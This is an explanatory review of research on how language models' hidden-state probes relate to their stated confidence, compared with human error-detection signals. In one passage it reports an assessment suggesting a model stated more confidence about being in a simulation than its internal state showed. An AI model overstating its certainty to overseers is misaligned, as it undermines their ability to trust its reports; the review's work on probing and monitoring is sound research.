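
Part of this success needed very little computation by the model. Before the first layer, the numbers for each token depend only on which token it is. A probe on the average of these numbers had an AUROC of about 0.91, so it could detect many of the errors from the tokens alone, such as an unexpected unit or an extra zero. Later layers added to this information and carried it to the last token, where a probe before the first layer had an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

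The same probe was close to chance at predicting which altered problems would end in failure (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). It flagged 96% to 100% of the altered problems, so it barely separated those the model would recover from and those it would not. A probe trained to predict failure might have done better.

Goel and colleagues counted a failure only when the model solved the clean version of a problem but got the altered version wrong. The models solved just 23% to 31% of the clean problems in standard mode, so most wrong answers to altered problems did not count. The test therefore measures whether the inserted error changed the outcome, which is narrower than whether the final answer was wrong.

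The result also rests on few cases. The reported percentages are consistent with 86 problems per condition. For one 4B model, they correspond to 25 right answers on clean problems and 24 on altered ones, so at most 25 of its altered problems could have counted as failures. If each problem counts once, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.5 would extend at least 0.13 either side. A weak ability to predict failure could easily have gone unnoticed in any one model, though all five results were close to 0.5.

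When asked for their confidence, the models almost always gave the lowest or highest values, and they were wrong about equally often with either. The four standard setups never expressed doubt in the text without being asked.

Detecting an error in the context differs from detecting one's own failure in two ways. First, an inserted error is usually something the model would not have written. If the context contains "6 × 7 = 43", a model that can multiply can detect the error. When the model writes a wrong result itself, the computation it would need to detect the error is often the same one that produced it. Second, an error in the context has already happened, while failure depends on what the model does next. The model might recalculate the step, or it might use the correct result and then make a mistake elsewhere. A probe that detects errors in the context almost perfectly can therefore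 be useless for predicting whether the model will fail.

### What hidden states add to the outputs

A probe that beats stated confidence and a simple text classifier may still only duplicate what the model's outputs would show if properly combined. To test for this, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a baseline from the question, the answer, its wording and format, the token probabilities, the agreement among repeated answers and, on one of the two tasks, stated confidence. They then added a hidden-state probe and measured how much the AUROC rose.

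Both tasks concerned computer security. In the open-recall task, a model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its catalogue number. An answer counted as an error only if it contained a nonexistent number, so giving an existing number for the wrong technique or weakness was not counted as an error. The other task used multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Outputs combined | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
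|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The hidden states added least on open recall, where their results looked most impressive, with an AUROC above 0.9. For Qwen, a classifier given only the catalogue numbers in the answer reached 0.983. The same invented numbers could appear in the training and test answers, so the classifier could learn which ones were fake.

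The gains on open recall were also small because there was little room to improve. Llama's combined outputs fell 0.029 short of a perfect score on open recall, and adding the hidden states closed about 14% of that gap. On multiple choice, the gap was much larger, and the hidden states closed about 17% of it. For Qwen, the figures were 14% and 16%. By this measure, the hidden states helped about equally on both tasks.

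A weak baseline can make the gain look much larger. When Li and colleagues left out the token probabilities and repeated answers, Qwen's gain on multiple choice rose from 0.029 to 0.257. The baseline had dropped from 0.820 to 0.568 and the combined detector had become slightly worse, so the larger gain did not mean that the hidden states were more informative. Giving the baseline more information shrank the gain. Llama usually explained its choice, and its gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline could use the explanation as well as the chosen option.

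A probe can still be practical even when it adds little to the output baseline, because the baseline needs several answers to every question, while the probe reads hidden states that the model computes anyway. On multiple-choice questions, the probe alone did slightly better than all the outputs combined.

### What a probe result supports

A high AUROC on new problems justifies using a probe to choose which answers to check, provided the problems resemble those it was trained on. It does not show that the hidden states contain information about a particular attempt. That requires the probe to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem, and the evidence so far points to a modest signal. Researchers also need to compare the probe with a strong reader of the text before claiming that the information is missing from what the model writes. The broader claim that it is missing from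 the outputs altogether requires a baseline like the one Li and colleagues built, and the hidden states added a little to that baseline.

None of these comparisons shows that a model has access to the signal and fails to report it. To show that it has access, researchers would need to change the signal inside the model and see whether the rating changes.

The experiments by Yuan, Goel, Li and their colleagues all used open models, because researchers need the hidden states to train a probe. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and its result comes from cross-validation alone. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On fairly easy general-knowledge questions, the probes could predict which option a model would choose well before its written reasoning revealed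 the choice. This gap was much smaller on hard science questions, and for DeepSeek-R1 it almost disappeared. But the probes predicted the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they did not detect errors. Interrupting the model and making it answer immediately also revealed its choice early.

There is even less evidence from closed models. In a 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its Claude models, Anthropic reported that analyses of Claude Mythos 5's internal activity "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements about whether it was in a simulation were more confident than its internal state. The assessment did not test whether a probe could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

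## How a language model's stated confidence relates to its internal signal

In several 2026 experiments, Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether altering a signal inside a language model changes the model's stated confidence. They mostly used short factual questions, which the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

### Answering, judging and answering again

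Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, gave 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model gave a short answer, always choosing the most probable token.
2. It rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
3. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its own answer, and replied "Y" or "N" when asked if the answer was correct.
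4. It then saw its verdict as well, and gave what it now believed to be the correct answer.

The model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly on its first attempt and 79.2% on its second. Recognising errors may not explain all of this improvement, because the first prompt forbade reasoning but the second answers often included it. Written reasoning can help a model even if it has not detected a mistake.

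In the third step, the model accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it reported only 32% of its errors. Its sensitivity (d') was 1.67, with a strong bias towards "correct". The students in the 2001 antisaccade experiment had similar results, reporting about 40% of their errors with a d' of roughly 1.8. The model's figures also nearly match the worked example of a single signal with a high reporting threshold, so its unreported errors alone are not evidence of a second, hidden error detector.

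The model was better at rejecting wrong answers from another source than its own. For 1,929 of the questions, the researchers had another model write false answers and presented them as a candidate's. Sensitivity was 2.57 for plausible false answers and 5.08 for ones from an unrelated subject. A model's own errors are probably harder for it to detect because they are the answers to which it gave the highest probability. Experiments with inserted errors can therefore overstate how well a model detects its own.

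### What the probe predicted

The researchers then examined the hidden state at the line break just after the answer in the third step. A language model processes text in order, so this state can depend on the question and the answer but not on the later instruction to check the answer. Among wrong answers, a probe on this state separated those the model would reject from those it would accept with an AUROC of 0.958. Stated confidence alone reached 0.737, a combination of the model's outputs reached 0.715, and token probability was no better than guessing (0.481).

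The result shows that most of the information behind the model's verdict on its answer was present before the model processed the instruction to give that verdict. This is a narrower claim than Kumaran and colleagues' conclusion that the model has more information about its own accuracy than its confidence rating expresses. The probe was trained to predict the model's verdict, not whether the answer was right, and every answer in this comparison was wrong. When the model was going to accept a wrong answer, the probe usually predicted that it would, so the probe was not detecting errors that the model's verdict missed. The EEG classifiers that predict which errors people will report have the same limitation.

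The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted. In both groups, about a third of the new answers were right. The model's outputs did not predict which of these 856 changes would produce a right answer (AUROC 0.475), but a probe applied after the first answer weakly predicted it (AUROC 0.614, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.66).

This is better evidence of unstated knowledge, because success depends on the right answer and not on the model's verdict. But the kind of question might explain much of it. A classifier that used only the words and lengths of the question and answer predicted whether second answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.585. It is unclear whether that figure refers to the same 856 answers. The probe still helped after the researchers controlled for how often the model got each question right in 20 other attempts. However,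 that check's test statistic was about ten times as large as the one for the 856 changes, so the check probably included many more answers.

The probe predicted successful corrections better in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774), and when Gemma was given the false answers written for the experiment (0.81 to 0.86). But in the false-answer test, Gemma could often have answered the question correctly by itself, so a probe could do well just by recognising which questions the model could answer.

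### Changing the stored signal

To test whether the state after the answer affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues used activation patching on 1,000 questions. They first replaced the input for the answer's tokens with an average taken from other questions, so that the model could no longer tell which answer it was judging. Its d' fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then restored the original hidden state at a single position and layer. Restoring the state just after the answer at layer 30 brought d' back to 0.89, a recovery of

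(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 74%.

Restoring the next position had no effect, even though a probe could also predict the verdict from that position. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses the information where the probe finds it.

The state after the answer was enough to restore most of the model's error detection, but the model could also detect errors without it. When the researchers left the answer intact and replaced only this state with an average, d' changed by no more than about 0.06. Replacing the last token of the answer reduced d' much more, to 0.82 at layer 27, and replacing both positions reduced it to 0.31. The two positions seem to carry some of the same information, so either can compensate for the loss of the other.

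Patching alone cannot show that the stored information is an evaluation of the answer, because the state might only record which answer the model gave, leaving later layers to evaluate it. In an earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility for stated confidence by taking the state after one answer and inserting it after the answer to a different question. If the state only recorded the answer, the swap should have disrupted the rating without pushing it in a particular direction. Instead, a state from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence answer. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between answers with similar confidence.

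Steering gave a similar result. When the researchers added a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence answers, the ratings rose or fell accordingly. Steering just after the answer worked best at layers 21 to 25, while steering just before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35. This order suggests the model forms the signal after the answer and later passes it to the place where it writes the rating.

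They also blocked the position that produces the rating from reading some other positions directly. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the stored state changed up to 21%, but only with a short prompt. With the full prompt, it made no difference, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between.

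Unlike the failed attempts to improve written mathematical solutions, these experiments show that altering a hidden state can change the confidence a model states.

The stored state contains information beyond how probable the words were. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the stored state explained 38%. But the additional information did not make stated confidence more accurate. In the error-detection experiment, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for token probability.

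Kumaran and colleagues relate their results to a distinction from research on human decisions between first-order accounts, in which confidence comes from the same evidence as the choice, and second-order accounts, in which a partly separate process evaluates the choice. They argue that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors because the evidence behind its answer always favors that answer. This claim is too strong, since the most probable of many answers might have a probability of only 30%, which is reason enough to call it probably wrong. A better argument for a separate evaluation is that token probability could not predict which wrong answers the model would reject.

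### Confidence and the decision to answer

A stored signal that influences what a model says about an answer might also influence whether it gives that answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 four-option factual questions, then repeated them with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the questions it answered right. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when the adjusted token probability of its answer was about 77%. A person might have a similar threshold for reporting an error.

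The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. This is limited evidence about confidence, because the researchers found the steering direction by comparing trials in which the best answer was much more probable than abstaining with trials in which the two were close. Steering along that direction could change how likely the model is to abstain without changing how it evaluates its answers.

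In all four models tested, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probability, but it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated this mismatch in eight models. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence with no information about the next step. It then decided whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". On average, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 AUROC. Token probability predicted the two about equally well.

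The hidden states of Gemma 4 31B showed a larger imbalance between predicting the model's later decision and predicting whether its answer was right. Just after the answer, one probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53, so much of the information about the decision appeared only once the model had answered. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready the model is to commit to its answer.

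But a genuine estimate of correctness could also predict the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model's estimate is too high for any answer that names a famous person. The model will state high confidence in these answers and also give them to the user. Because the same error affects both its stated confidence and its decisions, they agree with each other more than either agrees with the facts.

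Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four models without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The model in the example would give the same result if its token probabilities did not share its bias towards famous names. The data therefore show that confidence and commitment have a common source that only partly tracks correctness, but not whether that source is a readiness to commit or a poor estimate of correctness.

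### Nearly orthogonal directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared two kinds of probe in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one prompt, they asked the model only to answer a question, and they trained an accuracy probe on the hidden states from that prompt. In the other, they asked how confident the model was that it could answer correctly and told it not to solve the problem, and they trained a confidence probe on those hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, on new questions, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

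The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. For two directions a and b, the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite ways. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents how likely it is to be right separately from its stated confidence.

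We would expect unrelated directions to be nearly orthogonal. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B contains 3,584 numbers, so the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. But orthogonal probes can still give related readings. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and three questions produced the states (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). A probe that reads only the first number is orthogonal to one that reads only the second, yet both give the same reading for all three questions. The correlation between two probes' readings depends on how the hidden states vary as well as on the angle between the probes.

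Miao and Ungar recognised part of this problem and ran further tests. They found ten directions that together contained nearly all the linear information about accuracy, and removed them from the hidden states. A confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power, depending on the layer. This is better evidence of separation than the cosine, because in the two-number example, removing everything that predicted the first number would also have removed the second. When they removed the confidence directions instead, an accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its power. There was still some overlap, since the best-matched combinations of accuracy and confidence directions had correlations of up to 0.40.

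The relationship between the accuracy and confidence directions also changed with the prompt. For this comparison, the researchers defined each direction as the difference between the average hidden states for high and low values. When the prompt asked only for confidence, their cosine reached 0.26. When it asked for a confidence rating followed by a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the instructions alone must have produced the difference.

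This is consistent with evidence that a stored signal influences stated confidence. When Kumaran's group altered the hidden state after an answer, stated confidence changed too. Miao and Ungar examined the state before an answer and found that the information predicting stated confidence mostly differs from the information predicting accuracy. Both results would follow if models base their ratings on a signal that only loosely tracks correctness. In Gemma 4, Kumaran found that the directions for correctness and for the later decision were nearly orthogonal even after the answer (cosine −0.01).

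The two groups explain overconfidence differently. Miao and Ungar think the model has accurate information about its chances but fails to use it when stating its confidence. Kumaran's group thinks the model expresses part of its stored signal, but that this signal is more closely tied to commitment than to correctness. Steering along the accuracy direction alone could help show whether models use accuracy information at all when they rate their confidence.

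### Making statements follow the signal

Several researchers have tried to make models state the confidence that a probe finds. They usually judge the result by calibration error. To calculate it, they group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for half of its answers, of which 70% are right, and 50% confidence for the rest, of which 50% are right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so its calibration error is 0.10.

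In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, an 8-billion-parameter model answered questions about future events using news articles. Its stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe of its hidden states, but the two were equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Answers with a stated probability of 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those with a stated probability of 75% were right 44% of the time. A table that converted each stated probability into the matching success rate could correct this overconfidence without using the hidden states.

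The study repeated the test on two GLM models that had no special training in forecasting:

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

In the GLM models, the probes also ranked answers better than the stated probabilities did. But in some cases the written reasoning already contained the answer or a probability, which could have helped the probes. When the researchers excluded those cases, the probe's lead in AUROC fell from 0.099 to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a 95% interval that just included zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, it rose slightly, from 0.092 to 0.110 (interval 0.069 to 0.149). So at least in GLM-4.5-Air, the hidden states contained information about correctness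 that the stated probabilities lacked.

The researchers also changed the evidence given to the 8-billion-parameter model by removing a news article or adding a false one. The probe's reading and the stated forecast moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. In 107 cases, removing an article clearly changed the forecast but not the written reasoning, and the probe's reading still usually moved with the forecast. The researchers call the probe a "lie detector" for this reason. But anyone could have seen the article's influence without a probe by comparing the stated forecasts from before and after the removal.

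Miao and Ungar used steering to make a model's stated confidence match the estimates of their accuracy probe. For each question, the probe estimated the model's chance of success, and the researchers chose a steering strength that would produce about that number. On competition mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that the probe's estimates were useful and that steering can control the number a model writes. However, the researchers read the accuracy signal and chose the number themselves, so the results don't show that the model learned to use its own signal.

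Calibration can improve for reasons unrelated to the intended signal. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) describes a training method based on a direction that represents how ambiguous a question is. Training with random directions also improved calibration, although less. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), weakening a direction linked to overconfidence improved calibration, but the benefit usually levelled off or shrank once the weakening passed a moderate strength.

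A more lasting approach is to train the model on the probe's estimates. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* calls its version probe-guided self-distillation. A reasoning model answered trivia questions many times, and a probe scored each attempt just before the final answer. The researchers replaced the stated confidence in each text with the probe's score, then trained the base version of the model on the edited texts. In one case, the model had wrongly named York as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, with a confidence of 85. The researchers changed the 85 to the probe's score of 66 and left the wrong answer in place.

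After this training, Qwen3-14B stated its confidence without the probe. Its calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on new questions from the same trivia collection, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on three other collections. Training on the same kind of text without the new numbers left the model nearly as poorly calibrated as before, so the improvement came from the numbers.

After training, the model's stated confidence mostly reflected how likely it was to answer a question correctly, not whether a particular answer was wrong. The original probe separated right from wrong answers to the same question with an AUROC of only about 0.65. Giving every answer to a question the average score for that question lowered calibration error on the other collections further, to 0.099. A model trained this way can be well calibrated and still give nearly the same confidence to its right and wrong answers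 to a question.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried something similar with Gemma 3 4B, but without a probe to set the targets. The model answered each training question ten times, and the number of right answers determined the confidence it was trained to state. Counting right answers requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes the targets as coming from the model's own samples and not from an outside judge of correctness. Before seeing the results, Cacioli registered a plan to train only on questions where the model's most common answer was right.

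The planned experiment failed. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so the model learned to output 95% confidence almost every time.

Cacioli then ran an unplanned version without the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774. Shuffling the confidence targets between questions gave an AUROC of only 0.501, so the gain depended on matching each target to its question. But the model now gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% for nearly every answer. It was right on 22.3% of the answers it rated 5% and on 77.1% of those it rated 95%, so both ratings were too extreme. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. Because Cacioli chose this version after seeing the first one fail, the result needs replication.

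The model had in effect learned to report its confidence as yes or no. In the simplest signal detection model, its answers correspond to a d' of about 1.5. If it had reported the same evidence on a fine scale, its AUROC would have been about 0.86, close to the 0.84 of the best probe on the original model. Some of the remaining gap between stated confidence and the probe may therefore come from the two-value scale rather than from missing information.

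Training can also transfer a probe's estimates to another predictor without changing the model's stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* describes a predictor that reads the model's hidden states before an answer and learns to match a probe that reads them afterwards. This could help a system decide when to look something up.

### The signal during a conversation

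All of these methods assume that a probe trained to recognise right answers still does so when the situation changes. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested this in short conversations. Tran trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a question was right, then kept the probe's weights fixed. The user then asked again, agreed, said the answer was wrong, or gave another answer.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 81 wrong answers to trivia questions were still wrong after the user asked again. A probe of the model's internal signal gave a higher estimate that the answer was right for 79 of the 80 distinct questions involved. The estimate also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and fell when it switched from right to wrong. The model's stated confidence tended to fall as the conversation went on, even when its accuracy was unchanged or improving.

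Tran takes this to mean that the probe's reading follows the answer the model keeps, rather than whether that answer is true. But a signal of truth should also rise when a wrong answer becomes right and fall when a right one becomes wrong. Only the rise on repeated errors is evidence against a truth signal. The probe may respond partly to correctness and partly to repetition, which would explain all three changes.

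In the main analysis, Tran also trained the probe and tracked its readings on the same questions. On new questions, the pattern clearly held only for Qwen2.5-7B. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support after Tran trimmed its answers, but four other models did not show the pattern reliably. Tran did not alter the hidden states, so the experiment cannot show whether the signal helps keep an answer in place.

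Asking the model again fixed only two of the 81 persistent errors, and starting a new chat fixed none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. For these errors, a higher probe reading after a repeated answer would have been misleading, because the model had only given the same kind of wrong answer again.

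## What the human results support about language models

An internal measurement disagrees with a report when a person denies an error that produced an ERN, or when a model states 95% confidence in an answer that a probe scores as wrong. But researchers obtain the two measurements in different ways and know different things about them.

| | Early brain signal (ERN) | Later brain signal (Pe) | Probe on a model's hidden states |
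|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal is | Negative voltage within about 100 milliseconds of the response | Positive voltage about 200 to 500 milliseconds after the response | Weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state |
| How researchers found it | By averaging the EEG after many errors | By averaging the EEG after many errors | By training a classifier on answers marked right or wrong |
| Whether it works on single cases | Poorly, because of noise | Moderately (AUROC about 0.7 for errors) | Often well across questions, but only modestly between attempts at the same question |
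| Whether it affects behaviour | Uncertain; people can report errors without it | Probably reflects the evidence behind reports, but nobody has altered it directly | Altering stored confidence changes ratings; altering an error direction has not reliably improved answers |
| What counts as the report | A button press or an answer to a question | A button press or an answer to a question | A number or word the model writes when asked |

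### Averaged voltages and trained probes

The ERN has much the same direction and timing in each new group of people. Researchers choose the electrodes and time windows where errors and correct responses differ, but training a probe gives them far more freedom. A probe typically has thousands of weights, so if it is trained on 100 marked answers, it can pick up almost anything that happens to accompany the wrong ones, such as an unfamiliar topic.

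Yuan and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search on the 3B model's hidden states. This method looks for a direction separating true from false without using marked answers. It had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.95 for the probe, which suggests how much the marked answers contribute, though the method may have found a different feature. But the model had no marked answers either when it rated its confidence, so 0.95 is a poor estimate of what it could have reported.

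Training choices can even reverse what a probe seems to show. Subhnil and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden states. One scored solutions ruined by a single step better than other recoverable failures in 76% of comparisons, and the other did so in only 40%. The probes differed in several ways, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

The closest human counterpart to a probe is an EEG classifier trained to distinguish correct from wrong responses. Boldt's classifier had an AUROC of 0.71, lower than that of the best probes. Scalp recordings are very noisy, so this difference does not mean that models register their errors better than people do.

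The ERN also shows when the brain responded to the error. Probes have done worse at locating mistakes in written reasoning. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to find the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, but no single probe beat a rule that picked a late step based only on the solution's length. In the 8B model, the probe did give a weaker sign of the failing step, since its estimate of success was lower there than at other steps in similar positions.

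### What people and models report

Psychologists use people's reports as the working standard for error awareness because they have nothing better. Researchers have not agreed to treat language models' reports the same way. A model learns to write confidence ratings from human text and later training, and a rating could be accurate even if the model has no awareness of its errors.

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that, across ten models and five datasets, stated confidence had almost no relation to accuracy before fine-tuning and a much stronger one afterwards. Those models judged whether they knew an answer before answering. Gemma 3 27B rated its answers after giving them, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers fairly well without special training (AUROC 0.74).

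The rating can also depend on how researchers ask for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They asked for confidence in three ways:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

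If the numbers, labels and choices all measured the same confidence, they should have ranked the questions similarly. Ghosh and colleagues had set a minimum correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, −0.07 between numbers and choices, and 0.25 between labels and choices.

About 87% of the numerical ratings were 90 or higher. Such a narrow range weakens correlations, but it does not explain the choices. A model with a 90% chance of being right would gain

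0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points

on average by answering, so it should never pass. The models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence.

Other results suggest more stability. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence had an average robustness score of 0.986 when researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer scored lower. Rewording a request is a smaller change than replacing a number with a choice, and Ghosh and colleagues tested only small models. Stable ratings can also be uninformative, since a model that always outputs "95" is unaffected by wording. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem, in which models' ratings cluster around a few round numbers.

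A model may still use mostly the same components when the wording changes. *Wired for Overconfidence* identified the components of a 3B model that contributed most to its inflated confidence. Under three rewordings, three or four of the top five components stayed the same, although the size of the measured effect varied about threefold.

Token probability depends on the prompt too. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The AUROC for stated confidence was 0.70. The researchers' choice of preceding text can therefore change which measure looks better, much as the choice of baseline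 can change the apparent size of the Pe.

Human reports also depend on how researchers collect them. In the experiment by Steinhauser and Yeung, changing the penalties nearly doubled the share of errors that people reported but hardly changed their sensitivity. A shift in the threshold for reporting an error can explain that result, but not why a model would rank questions differently from one format to another. Coarse scales could account for some of the disagreement between formats.

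### Changing the signal and running the system again

Researchers can change one hidden state in a language model and rerun it with everything else identical, but they cannot repeat a human trial with only the ERN removed. Studies of patients with damage to the cingulate cortex are a rough substitute, but the patients' injuries also affected neighbouring areas. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that because researchers can intervene on models directly, they can reasonably demand evidence about mechanisms before accepting claims about models' self-knowledge.

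Patching can trace the route a signal takes. Kumaran and colleagues used it to restore error detection in Gemma 3 27B. It worked best at layer 15 for the last token of the answer, layer 30 for the position after it, and layer 35 for the end of the prompt. This order suggests that the evaluation begins at the answer and moves towards the place where the model gives its verdict. EEG recordings show that the ERN precedes the Pe, but not whether one contributes to the other.

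Removing what a probe detects does not always change the result. When Goel and colleagues replaced an inserted arithmetic error with a step the model had recomputed, the share of problems the probe flagged fell from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not improve. The inserted errors had lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points in the standard setups, so removing them could not have helped much.

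### Whether disagreement shows that the system "knew"

Yuan and colleagues write that a model "knows" from its first step whether its reasoning will succeed. Their comparison of the probe to a thermometer supports a weaker conclusion, because a thermometer can detect a fever that the patient has not noticed.

Saying that a system knew about an error is more reasonable if the system used information about it. In some human studies, some part of the person evidently did. People quickly corrected eye movements they did not report as errors, and typists slowed down after pressing a wrong key even when the screen showed the right letter.

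A brain signal on an unreported error may come from a doubt too weak to report, rather than from a certainty the person failed to express. In the betting experiment by Shalgi and Deouell, errors that people confidently denied produced an early voltage no larger than the one after correct responses (the CRN). A similar explanation could apply to a model, whose hidden state might contain a weak signal that an answer is wrong, below the threshold at which the model would report it.

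A probe can sometimes succeed using no more information than the words in the prompt provide. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would give inconsistent answers to a question. On factual questions, the probes usually became informative within the first few layers, but in 9 of 11 cases a classifier using only the prompt's word counts did at least as well as the probe at that layer. The probe at the best layer beat the word-count classifier in all 11 cases, with an average AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.81. Later layers may therefore add useful information, although choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the difference.

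Gemma 3 27B is a closer parallel to people who correct errors they deny, because it sometimes accepted a wrong answer as correct and then replaced it with the right one. But the researchers had prompted it to answer again, so it may have reached the right answer on the second attempt without having detected the mistake earlier.

### Whether the signal is more trustworthy than the report

Even an accurate probe can be wrong most of the time when it disagrees with a model, if the model rarely makes errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 5% are wrong. A probe flags 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones:

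| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags, or about 32%, are correct. If the model was confident in every answer, its report was right in the other 68% of disagreements. In the simplest signal detection model, this probe would have an AUROC of about 0.96, as high as the best result from Yuan and colleagues on new problems. Their model got 47% of its answers wrong, and at that error rate 89% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

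A stricter threshold would make the probe's flags more reliable. If it flagged only 1% of right answers, about 76% of the answers it flagged would be wrong, but it would miss about 40% of the errors. The original threshold is still useful for deciding which answers to check, because only 0.6% of the unflagged answers are wrong. But a flag at that threshold is a poor reason to reject any one answer.

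Human reports can be more reliable than a brain signal. In the 2001 antisaccade experiment, students missed most of their errors, but about 83% of the errors they reported were real. The men with cingulate damage reported their errors almost perfectly, even though the early voltage in their brain recordings hardly differed between errors and correct responses. A Pe can also follow a correct response when the overall outcome is bad.

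The typing experiments are the best evidence for trusting the internal signal, because the typists' speed was a better guide to what they had typed than their reports were. But the researchers had deliberately made the screen misleading, which put the reports at a disadvantage.

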